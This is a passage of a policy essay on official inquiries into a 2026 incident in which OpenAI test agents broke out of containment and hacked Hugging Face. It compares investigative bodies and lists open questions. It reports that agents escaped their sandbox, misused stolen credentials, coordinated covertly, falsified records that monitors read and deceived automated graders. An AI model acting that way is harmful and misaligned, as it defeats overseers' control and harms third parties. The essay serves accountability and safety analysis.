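The evidence differs too. Officials can fence off wreckage, but an agent's logs sit on the lab's own servers, and the lab's staff understand them best. Aviation investigators can also compare a flight with a certified design and compulsory procedures. Public Citizen complains that no legally enforceable standard governs how labs contain their models. If that is right, an AI inquiry would have to work out both what OpenAI did and what it should have done, which people will argue about even when they agree on the facts.

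### Small harm and risk without consent

Public Citizen's letter makes the point about risk most fully. OpenAI decided what its system could do, designed the test, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards, while Hugging Face and a customer of Modal suffered the break-ins. The objection is that the break-ins did little harm. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and as far as anyone knows the same is true of the other incidents. Governments do not hold inquiries into every computer intrusion, even though most intruders are criminals who intend harm.

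Booth replies that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* adds that Hugging Face was a $4.5 billion company with a dedicated cybersecurity team, and that a victim with fewer resources might have fared worse. Almost any accident could have been worse, so the strength of these arguments depends on why the harm stayed small. It would be somewhat reassuring about the next incident if the agents held back once they recognised a real target, but not if Hugging Face's staff stopped them or the agents had no use for anything more valuable.

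One of Anthropic's models stopped when it recognised a real target, but another carried on. Although the harm was small, nobody outside the labs can say how much of that was luck, and this is partly a reason to investigate.

The objection also doesn't answer the point about consent. Thinkable Review, which is unenthusiastic about AI regulators, compares the agents to a housebreaker who leaves muddy footprints and flicks through the bookshelf. The householder has a grievance even if nothing is missing. But low harm is relevant to how large an inquiry should be. Months of public hearings would be hard to justify over unwanted posts on a little-used wiki, while a break-in to the live systems of a company that serves millions of developers seems worth a few investigators' time.

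### Could the courts do the job?

According to Mugglehead, Clem Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, urged OpenAI to release detailed records of the agents' actions so that researchers could study them. The House Democrats also asked for the logs. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after their deadline, and mostly pointed them to material that it and others had already published.

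Casar (2026) replied that OpenAI had still not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency. Casar noted that OpenAI had also neither confirmed nor denied reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and complained that the outside investigators could not look beyond July 13, which excluded most of the period Branch had asked about.

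But a court can also order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that Trump argued on September 14 that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. Thinkable Review makes a better version of the argument. It contends that politicians do not need to settle whether an agent went rogue or how to build a sandbox, as long as they make the right people liable, because those people will then have to solve the problem themselves.

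Lawsuits are a serious alternative, and a campaign group has already sued OpenAI over the breach. But a victim cannot sue over a break-in it never discovered, and one that did discover it may prefer to stay on good terms with the lab. Delangue, for instance, proposed that OpenAI provide $100 million of computing power for defensive research. A settlement can also keep the documents private.

Criminal law has a different problem, which is intent. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, observed in an article his office published that the same acts by a human would be a felony. But the main federal hacking statute covers intentional access, and no evidence so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. The law professor Paul Ohm is more hopeful, and told senators that existing laws may provide some options (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From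 Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Trump's point also supports an inquiry more than it opposes one. If prosecutors and regulators already have the authority, they can use it to investigate, which is roughly what Carson and Steinhauser were asking the administration to do. But existing law probably won't produce a published account of the causes when nobody broke the law.

### Whose version of events?

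Labs can shape the story in their own favour without lying. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the word "rogue" moved the blame from OpenAI's experiment to its model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that official investigators can be misled by this framing too. They argue that an investigation into how the model behaved, rather than how managers designed and ran the test, risks making the company's defence for it.

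A lab may also gain from sounding alarmed. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* notes that sceptics could see such episodes as theatre for investors, since OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public and a frighteningly capable model is also an impressive product. So a company's account could overstate what its model can do and understate what its staff got wrong, both of which would focus attention on the model.

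OpenAI did, however, concede that it had missed early signs, and it reported that its own training had rewarded some of the bad behaviour. The signatories of the July 30 letter said that the company had "diligently reported" the incident. Seven weeks later, several of the same organisations told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. In between, researchers had exposed the German wiki episode, which OpenAI had not mentioned. The ten House members who wrote on September 15 objected to "self-selected public reporting", which describes the problem well because a lab can report one incident honestly and leave out another.

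Politicians also have reasons to shape a story, which worries people who expect hearings to turn into political theatre. The letters of August 10 came from one party, less than three months before congressional elections. In their request to the Speaker, Casar and colleagues also raised mass unemployment, which may be a fair subject for a hearing but has little to do with why a sandbox failed. They wanted chief executives as the main witnesses. Sam Altman can apologise, but he is unlikely to know why the on-call staff let a test continue on June 27. Those staff and their managers would be more useful witnesses.

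I think this objection is largely right about hearings with chief executives, but it does not apply equally to every official inquiry. Investigators can collect documents and interview engineers before any televised hearing. Before any of the 2026 incidents, Lieu (2025) proposed that the House create a select committee on AI, with witnesses under oath, public hearings and a dedicated staff. The staff matter most here because they would have time to read the logs. The September 15 letter shows that concern also crosses party lines to some extent, so an inquiry need not be partisan.

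### Ordinary failures and shared lessons

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, has argued that these were ordinary engineering failures, so on this view an inquiry would have no mystery to solve. Labs connected machines that they should have isolated, told models that they had no internet access without checking, and let tests continue after warnings. Security engineers have known for decades how to avoid such mistakes.

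Much of the record supports him. But Nguyen and colleagues start from a similar diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion, because if the cause lies in design and management, officials should examine both. Branch's complaint about a foreseeable failure also supports an inquiry. When a bridge collapses because of an ordinary bad weld, an inquiry is still useful because other bridges may have the same fault.

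Tests with the contractor Irregular led to incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and each lab looked at its own part. Nobody has published an account of why Irregular's tests kept going wrong. An outside body could ask Irregular and all four labs the same questions and compare the answers.

The labs did share some lessons without an official inquiry. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's statement and, MeriTalk reports, encouraged other labs to do the same. This counts against the claim that only an inquiry can spread the lessons. But it depended on OpenAI publishing first, and labs do not always publish, as Google's silence about its own breaches shows.

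Venkatasubramanian's description is also incomplete. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had built for them, and some falsified records of their own actions. An inquiry that looked only at firewalls and management would miss this. Nguyen and colleagues are right to warn against treating the model as the culprit. But the training that made it persistent and collaborative was also a management decision, and investigators cannot assess that decision without studying what the model did.

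### Expertise and national development

Even if the premises are sound, a government might be the wrong body to investigate. Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that everyone with responsibility for frontier AI was unprepared, including the government and Congress. In the commissioned investigation, even three specialists with OpenAI's help began with transcripts that left out most of the attack. A committee lawyer with the same transcripts might never have discovered the omission.

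Those calling for an inquiry proposed several remedies. Carson and Steinhauser wanted independent auditors, who could start quickly, to support the administration. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the breach as a reason to give more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. The new agency Arnold and Llerena proposed could build up its own specialists, but Congress would have to pass a law, fund the agency and wait for it to hire people.

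Borrowed experts may not be independent, because many of the people who can read these transcripts work for labs or depend on them for access. Thinkable Review warns of a regime in which the industry answers only to expert insiders. An official inquiry could reduce this danger by publishing its experts' ties to the labs and having officials decide its scope. An agency that hired people like those at METR and Redwood could combine their expertise with the power to demand evidence. The shortage of expertise is a better reason for a government to bring in outsiders than to leave the lab in charge.

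The last objection is that scrutiny would slow a country's AI industry while its rivals advance. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that Trump complained on August 7 that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". In September he warned that restrictions could benefit China, and senators at the September 30 hearing split over the same worry. Mint's editorial raised the concern that compulsory "kill switches" for AI models might hold back the countries that adopt them.

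These arguments are mainly about rules rather than inquiries. An inquiry takes up some employees' time and may expose trade secrets or security flaws, but investigators can keep parts of the evidence private. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, which is not a heavy burden for a company of its size. The incidents have disrupted OpenAI's work more, since it has repeatedly paused training in response to them.

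Opponents of regulation still have a reason to be wary, because most of those calling for an inquiry want it to lead to binding rules, and Carson and Steinhauser say so in their letter. Someone who thinks such rules would give China the lead might reasonably oppose an inquiry. But on September 9 OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national requirements, including rules on incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. That makes it harder to claim that the industry can't withstand official scrutiny. However, reporting rules for future incidents would not oblige the company to explain who let the tests continue in June.

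## What could an official inquiry establish that a lab's report cannot?

A lab chooses which questions its own report answers. An official inquiry can ask about the people who ran a test as well as the model they were testing, and some inquiries can compel answers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written by security specialists, says OpenAI's account still didn't settle what standards, controls and management structures the industry should adopt.

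METR and Redwood's joint report also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where one reader called for outside investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, the American air accident investigator, does get much better access than METR and Redwood did, but governments also have other kinds of official inquiry with quite different powers.

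### Who can demand what

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The table compares six bodies or procedures from the United States, Britain and Australia.

| Inquiry | Who starts it | Can it compel documents and sworn testimony? | Can it decide liability? | What must it publish? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB (US) | The board, which the law requires to investigate aircraft accidents | Yes, by subpoena | No | A report on the facts and probable cause | Usually 1–2 years |
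| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security or the president | No | No | Its advice, where possible | Under 8 months for Microsoft |
| Inquiries Act 2005 (UK) | A government minister | Yes, by order of the chair | No, though readers may infer it | Its report, minus anything the law or the public interest requires it to withhold | Often several years |
| Royal commission (Australia) | The governor-general, on the government's advice | Yes | No, but it can recommend prosecution | Nothing by statute, though governments normally publish | Often 1–4 years |
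| Congressional committee (US) | The committee's majority | Yes, by subpoena | No | Nothing | Weeks to years |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation (US) | The commission | Yes | It can bring a case, and rule on some itself | Nothing, unless it brings a case | Months to years |

The NTSB's great advantage is that it can start an investigation without having to persuade a politician. Its staff can enter accident sites, inspect company records and test aircraft parts. They rely on the manufacturer and the airline for technical help, much as METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI, but the board controls the investigation. In 2018, it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash because Tesla had published information about the crash before the board had checked it, though Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what its outside investigators could publish.

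The board has also investigated experimental software. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's data showed that the software had repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and had not predicted her path correctly. Twenty months later, the board concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers too little. One investigation therefore covered the software, the person on duty and the managers, and an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident would need to do the same.

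The NTSB's legal remit is transport, so Congress would have to pass a law before the NTSB or a similar agency could investigate an AI agent that breaks into a website. Congress would also have to decide what victims may do with the findings. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil lawsuit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies this ban to the report giving the probable cause and treats the investigator's factual report separately.

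Courts have enforced the ban on using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a federal court in Washington State threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that depended on it, although the other side had argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible. If Congress copied this rule for AI, a company like Hugging Face could read the official explanation of a breach but would have to prove its case in court with other evidence. The lab's engineers could then speak more freely to investigators.

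A British statutory inquiry or an Australian royal commission can compel witnesses too, but the government chooses the chair and writes the terms of reference. Ministers could write those terms to exclude their own officials, which matters because a British government body ran one of the tests that caused trouble in July. These inquiries also have little power over witnesses abroad, so a chair in London could not easily force an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco to appear.

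Congress has no such difficulty with American companies. Its committees also maintain that they do not have to accept a claim of lawyer-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential in court. This could matter because OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and might claim that CrowdStrike's findings are privileged. But House committee subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so an investigation started in autumn 2026 would need new ones in January.

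A regulator's investigation can lead to penalties, but it is often the least useful kind of inquiry for the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition laws, usually investigates in private and looks for breaches of those laws. If it found bad management but no breach, it could close the case without publishing what it learned.

### How a review board investigated Microsoft

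The closest precedent for an inquiry into a lab is probably the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). President Biden created the board by executive order in 2021. Lewis Silkin's *US Cyber Safety Review Board recommends specific actions* (2024) describes it as a partnership between government and industry experts. The board could not compel evidence.

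In May 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email held on Microsoft's servers. It got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, which allowed them to forge that proof of login. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have opened only personal accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software it also opened government and business accounts.

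Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the review on August 11, 2023. It was the board's third, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. The board interviewed 20 organisations, including victims and other cloud companies. The report came out on April 2, 2024, less than eight months after the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

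The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic replacement ready and no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old. Other major cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board could establish this only because it had asked those companies, and a company writing about its own breach cannot usually make that comparison.

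Victims told the board things that Microsoft might not have volunteered. State Department staff discovered the intrusion using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. The Commerce Department had not bought the log and could not reconstruct earlier events. Some people took Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he did not learn that hackers had been in his account until the FBI contacted him a month later.

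The board's most instructive discovery concerned Microsoft's explanation of how the hackers got the key. On September 6, 2023, the company announced in a post that it had finished its investigation. It said the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, and that the hackers had probably found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post unchanged.

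When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. Microsoft had also told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge their own risk. The board kept asking, and Microsoft corrected the post on March 12, 2024, more than six months after publishing it and eight days before the date on the board's report.

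The board therefore got a correction without a subpoena. It thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and believed that the company had answered its questions as well as it could. But Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, because it sells a great deal to the American government. The board had no power to force a less willing company to hand over evidence, and it could not be certain that Microsoft had shared all of its own. Even a subpoena would not have answered the central question of how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs to show it.

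The board was also vulnerable to the government that had created it. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had got into federal agencies through a supplier's software, but it reviewed a different problem first and never reported on SolarWinds. In 2023 his administration asked Congress to establish the board in law with a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board had to leave its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, unfinished.

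A statute would have made the board harder to abolish, since Congress would have had to agree, but it would not have protected the members from removal. The NTSB is established by statute and its members serve fixed terms, yet Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the agency continued its work without him.

### Ten questions about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident is 37 pages long and the joint report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The table lists ten questions that an official inquiry might ask and shows which would require legal powers to answer.

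| Question | What could answer it? | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When did OpenAI's alerts fire? | Published reports | June 27, July 5 and July 19, by OpenAI's account |
| 2. What did the agents reach at Hugging Face? | Published reports | Both companies have given accounts from their own records |
| 3. What earlier warnings existed, and who noticed them? | Published reports for the events; compelled evidence for who noticed | Agents had been breaking rules since May |
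| 4. Who approved the tests, and their restart on July 7? | Compelled evidence | No names or reasons |
| 5. Why did staff let the June 27 run continue, and whom did they tell? | Compelled evidence | Only that on-call staff thought stopping was not required |
| 6. Could agents falsify the records that OpenAI's monitors read? | Compelled evidence | OpenAI denies it, but outside investigators found false entries in their copies |
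| 7. Did a release date or other deadline influence the restart? | Compelled evidence | Nothing either way |
| 8. Did similar events go unreported? | Compelled evidence, and then only in part | Several did, at more than one lab |
| 9. Would OpenAI have come forward if Hugging Face had not? | No inquiry | OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki episode until researchers had |
| 10. Why did the agents attack, and would they have attacked a hospital? | No inquiry | The two reports disagree about the motive |

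The published answer to the third question is more troubling than the table shows. OpenAI found that on May 13 an agent in training had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On May 26, other agents found six more exposed credentials, and agents set up a program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in. But agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts almost seven weeks before they got into the company's production systems, and the public didn't learn of this earlier misuse until August 26.

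OpenAI does not explain whether the internal team that noticed rule-breaking in May saw the misuse of Hugging Face accounts, or whether anyone considered telling Hugging Face. The team's messages from the last week of May would probably settle both questions, and an inquiry could demand them.

The fourth and fifth questions also need few documents and witnesses. An inquiry would want the record that responders opened on June 27, the messages around it, and testimony from the on-call staff, their managers and whoever approved the restart. OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of this kind, including who may pause a test and who may approve its return. This suggests that staff had not always known who could stop a run. OpenAI needs clearer rules if the responder on June 27 lacked the authority to stop the run. But if the responder had that authority and judged the activity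 harmless, clearer rules would not have helped, and OpenAI needs people on call who can recognise a dangerous agent.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt Artifactory server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, about twelve hours after staff brought it online. Hacking tests resumed the next day, and the day after that an agent got through. OpenAI doesn't identify who or what made these attempts. Somebody may have been checking the repair. If agents made the attempts, OpenAI had a sign that the behaviour had continued after the rebuild, and an inquiry could ask whether anyone saw it.

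OpenAI also reports that two oversight groups, its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, reviewed its investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI doesn't say whether either group knew about the June break-in to Artifactory before July 20. An inquiry could find this out fairly quickly from minutes and emails.

To answer the sixth question, officials could have an engineer trace one agent's commands through the system and compare the record that reaches the monitor with the one OpenAI gave its outside investigators. OpenAI could arrange this demonstration voluntarily, which would reassure people more than another statement would.

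The eighth question is harder, and here an official inquiry has its clearest advantage over any single lab. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and wanted labs to log such events systematically. An inquiry could require each lab to produce its internal list and compare it with what the lab had published. It could also ask contractors and victims for their records. But a lab can list only the incidents it has detected, so a short list might mean that the lab had hardly looked.

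Even a well-equipped inquiry could not settle the last two questions, because they concern events that never happened. The breach was already public, so OpenAI's managers never had the option of keeping the whole affair secret, though the company's draft statements and legal advice from July 20 might show how eager they were to disclose. For the question about a hospital, investigators could build an imitation one on a closed network and see what agents do there. The test could be informative, but agents often take account of whether a target looks real, and an agent that recognised the imitation might behave differently.

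### The trouble with AI evidence

An official inquiry that compelled evidence would still have trouble reading it all. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem and had to leave most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts to AI analysts. Many of those transcripts contained more than a million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

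People can still check the AI analysts' work by reading a random sample of transcripts. If they read 300 and find no case of, say, an agent contacting a stranger, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of all the transcripts. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) But at 50 hours per transcript, reading 300 would take 15,000 hours, or about a year for eight people. And 1% of the 1,300 transcripts is 13, which could include something serious.

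An easier check is to hide known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the AI analysts catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, they probably miss about a fifth of similar cases. Investigators would learn much less about kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to include.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether the investigators could have used models from other companies, because the models that did the analysis came from the same family as some of the agents that misbehaved. An official inquiry could use several unrelated models and have people read the passages where their analyses differ. OpenAI would understandably object to sending its secrets to Anthropic or Google, but officials could run openly available models on their own computers.

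Another commenter feared that no single transcript would reveal misconduct that agents had divided among themselves. This has already partly happened. One agent appointed itself coordinator, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might see an agent doing a small technical chore and not know what it was for.

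Investigators also can't simply run the incident again. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same agent may act differently when given the same task twice. In July, small differences could spread as agents read and answered one another's messages. If the coordinator had found the board a day later, or never found it, the attack might have gone differently. Hugging Face and OpenAI have also repaired many of the weaknesses that the agents used, so a faithful rerun would require copies of the old systems.

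Reruns are more useful for measuring how often something happens. Investigators can run the same test hundreds of times, then remove one factor, such as the impossible tasks or the shared server, and see whether break-ins become rarer. OpenAI did something similar when it compared its commercial instructions with those it uses for testing. Reruns could show, for example, that impossible tasks make attacks ten times as likely, but they would not prove that impossible tasks caused this particular attack. The general finding would be enough for most people who write safety rules.

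A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so the agents' reasoning is not a reliable confession, though investigators will be tempted to treat it as one. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An inquiry can't fill such gaps by questioning the agent, because a fresh copy of the model has no memory of the incident and may produce a plausible but false reason.

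The reasoning from July still has some value as evidence. OpenAI found that agents were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, and when an agent writes out a plan and then carries it out, the written plan is fairly good evidence of what it intended. Motives are harder to establish, and the two reports disagree about them. An inquiry could test both accounts against what the agents did, such as which files they opened first and whether they stopped searching once they had solutions. It might well conclude that different agents had different motives. Even the wording of the reasoning can be obscure, and Wijk and colleagues marked passages where they were unsure what an agent had meant.

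Some physical evidence may already be gone. On July 20, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had taken over, and began rebuilding the connected database and storage. This was sensible, since agents had held administrator rights over the machines. OpenAI mentions preserving the Artifactory server's storage on July 5 and the agents' files on an outside platform on July 20, but doesn't say whether it copied the wiped machines first. Microsoft's missing logs show how much lost evidence can matter. An official inquiry may take months to set up, so a rule that labs must keep copies from the first day could be more useful than a subpoena a year later.

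The research prototype, the most important piece of evidence, still exists, but only OpenAI can use it. OpenAI stopped all work with the prototype by July 25, and has encrypted it and put it in secure storage. It had good security reasons, because a thief could use the model. But every experiment on why the prototype behaved as it did requires running it again. Tests on GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor substitute, since few of the agents involved ran on that model.

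Officials could have OpenAI run the experiments while their own specialists watched, or move the model to a secure government laboratory. The first arrangement would leave OpenAI's staff in control of the equipment. The second would create another place where someone could steal the model or its agents could escape. Either way, the inquiry would need the right to test the model as well as to see documents. The NTSB has explicit legal power to test aircraft parts, but an ordinary subpoena covers only existing records, so it could not produce the results of experiments that nobody has yet run.

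## What have American and British investigations obtained so far?

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on OpenAI's agents, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had declined to attend. The same day, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating several labs. California has since added more to the public record than Congress, the FTC or the British Parliament, mainly by learning how many incidents OpenAI had counted.

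### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

A letter from a member of Congress is a request, so a company can answer it fully, answer it partly or ignore it, with little risk beyond bad publicity and a stronger demand later. Knowingly making a false statement to a committee's investigation can be a crime, so the company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague answers to specific ones.

An invitation to a hearing is no more binding than a letter. Evasion is harder at a hearing because a senator can ask a follow-up question on the spot, but this only works if the witness knows the facts. Companies that agree to send a witness usually choose who it is.

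Anyone who defies a congressional subpoena can face prosecution for contempt, though the full House or Senate normally has to vote on it first and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. A state attorney general or the FTC can ask a court to enforce a demand. Subpoenas can still be slow because companies often argue for months about their scope.

### What members of Congress asked OpenAI

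Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation in a letter to Altman dated September 9, according to Reuters, citing "new, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face incident. The evidence came from OpenAI's technical report. Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, and gave it until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records.

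According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. Those documents could explain why on-call staff let the June 27 run continue and who approved the return to testing on July 7. But Hawley also planned to look into the risk that AI could kill everyone, which researchers at Anthropic had warned about that week, and asked who is liable when AI goes rogue. A company can answer those broader questions at length without discussing the June 27 run.

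Hawley complained that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. He was right, given the dates OpenAI had set. Axios reports that he also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report, which is harder to judge without the unredacted version. The outside investigators' assurance about redactions covered only their own report.

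Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on September 9 and requested answers by September 24. According to TechSpot, he asked about earlier containment failures, the websites that agents used to coordinate, and the restrictions on the outside investigators. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models themselves. I think Van Hollen's request was sensible because it would have given the material to people who could understand it.

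Some of the correspondence was much friendlier. Andy Ogles (2026), the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman on July 31 that he looked forward to working with industry. He pointed out that safety restrictions on AI models can also stop defenders from using the models to investigate an attack.

OpenAI responded publicly to Hawley and Van Hollen by saying it had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It had given House Democrats a similar answer on August 31.

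Two days later, Casar sent a follow-up letter listing the information that the House Democrats had failed to get. A footnote in OpenAI's answer mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The company had not explained how, before the tests began, it classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its system of risk levels and matching safeguards. It also had not accounted for the credentials and data that its agents took. Casar set a new deadline of September 15.

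By late November, no reply from OpenAI to Hawley or Blumenthal had become public, nor had any Senate subpoena. OpenAI may have replied privately, since committees often keep such replies confidential during an investigation. Unlike Casar, Hawley had a realistic route to a subpoena because he belonged to the majority party.

### The Senate hearing

The witnesses at Hawley's hearing on September 30 included Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. None of them could describe from experience how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings in June 2026.

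According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Since roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and 700 attacked Hugging Face, about 88% stayed off the board and 93% took no part in the attack. Investigators would want to know whether the agents that stayed off the board had recognised that it was off limits or had never found it. Painter presumably knew the figure from METR's commissioned investigation, in which case the senators publicised it but did not have to extract it.

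Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that this had already happened a year earlier. Researchers studying an OpenAI model in 2025 had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence about their motives in July 2026, but a later inquiry might not have reasoning that investigators can understand. Investigators could train other models to translate it, but Hobbhahn thought this would be a "very brittle solution".

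Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents publicly. Hawley focused more on liability, arguing that AI developers should have to pay for the damage they cause, like other manufacturers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several lawmakers supported Painter's call for companies and the government to publish more about incidents, but that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

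### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over the dangers their technology poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Reuters called the investigation the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

The FTC has not made public anything it has obtained, which is normal during an investigation. When it publishes what it learns about an industry, the process can take a long time. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their AI partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. If the new investigation leads to a similar report on a similar timetable, that report would come out in autumn 2027.

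Fifteen states, led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, have also asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face incident. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. By OpenAI's account, the research prototype behind most of the attack ran only in tests, so at least one office had a basic fact wrong when it joined the inquiry.

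California has got further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in September and served the subpoena on September 30. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On November 16, Bonta sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community.

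In its complaint, California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI gave a number to an office that could take it to court, but not to the House Democrats who had asked it almost the same question in August.

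It is unclear whether the subpoena produced the count. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta said his office was asking "additional questions", so OpenAI may already have answered some. Even if OpenAI volunteered the count, it knew Bonta could demand it.

The gap between 27 and 80 is not evidence of more than 50 secret break-ins. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, which nobody has independently confirmed as cyberattacks. The press accounts of the complaint do not define losing control, so a single incident might be an agent using a forbidden route to download a harmless file, or it might be the whole Hugging Face attack. Some incidents may also have stayed inside OpenAI's network.

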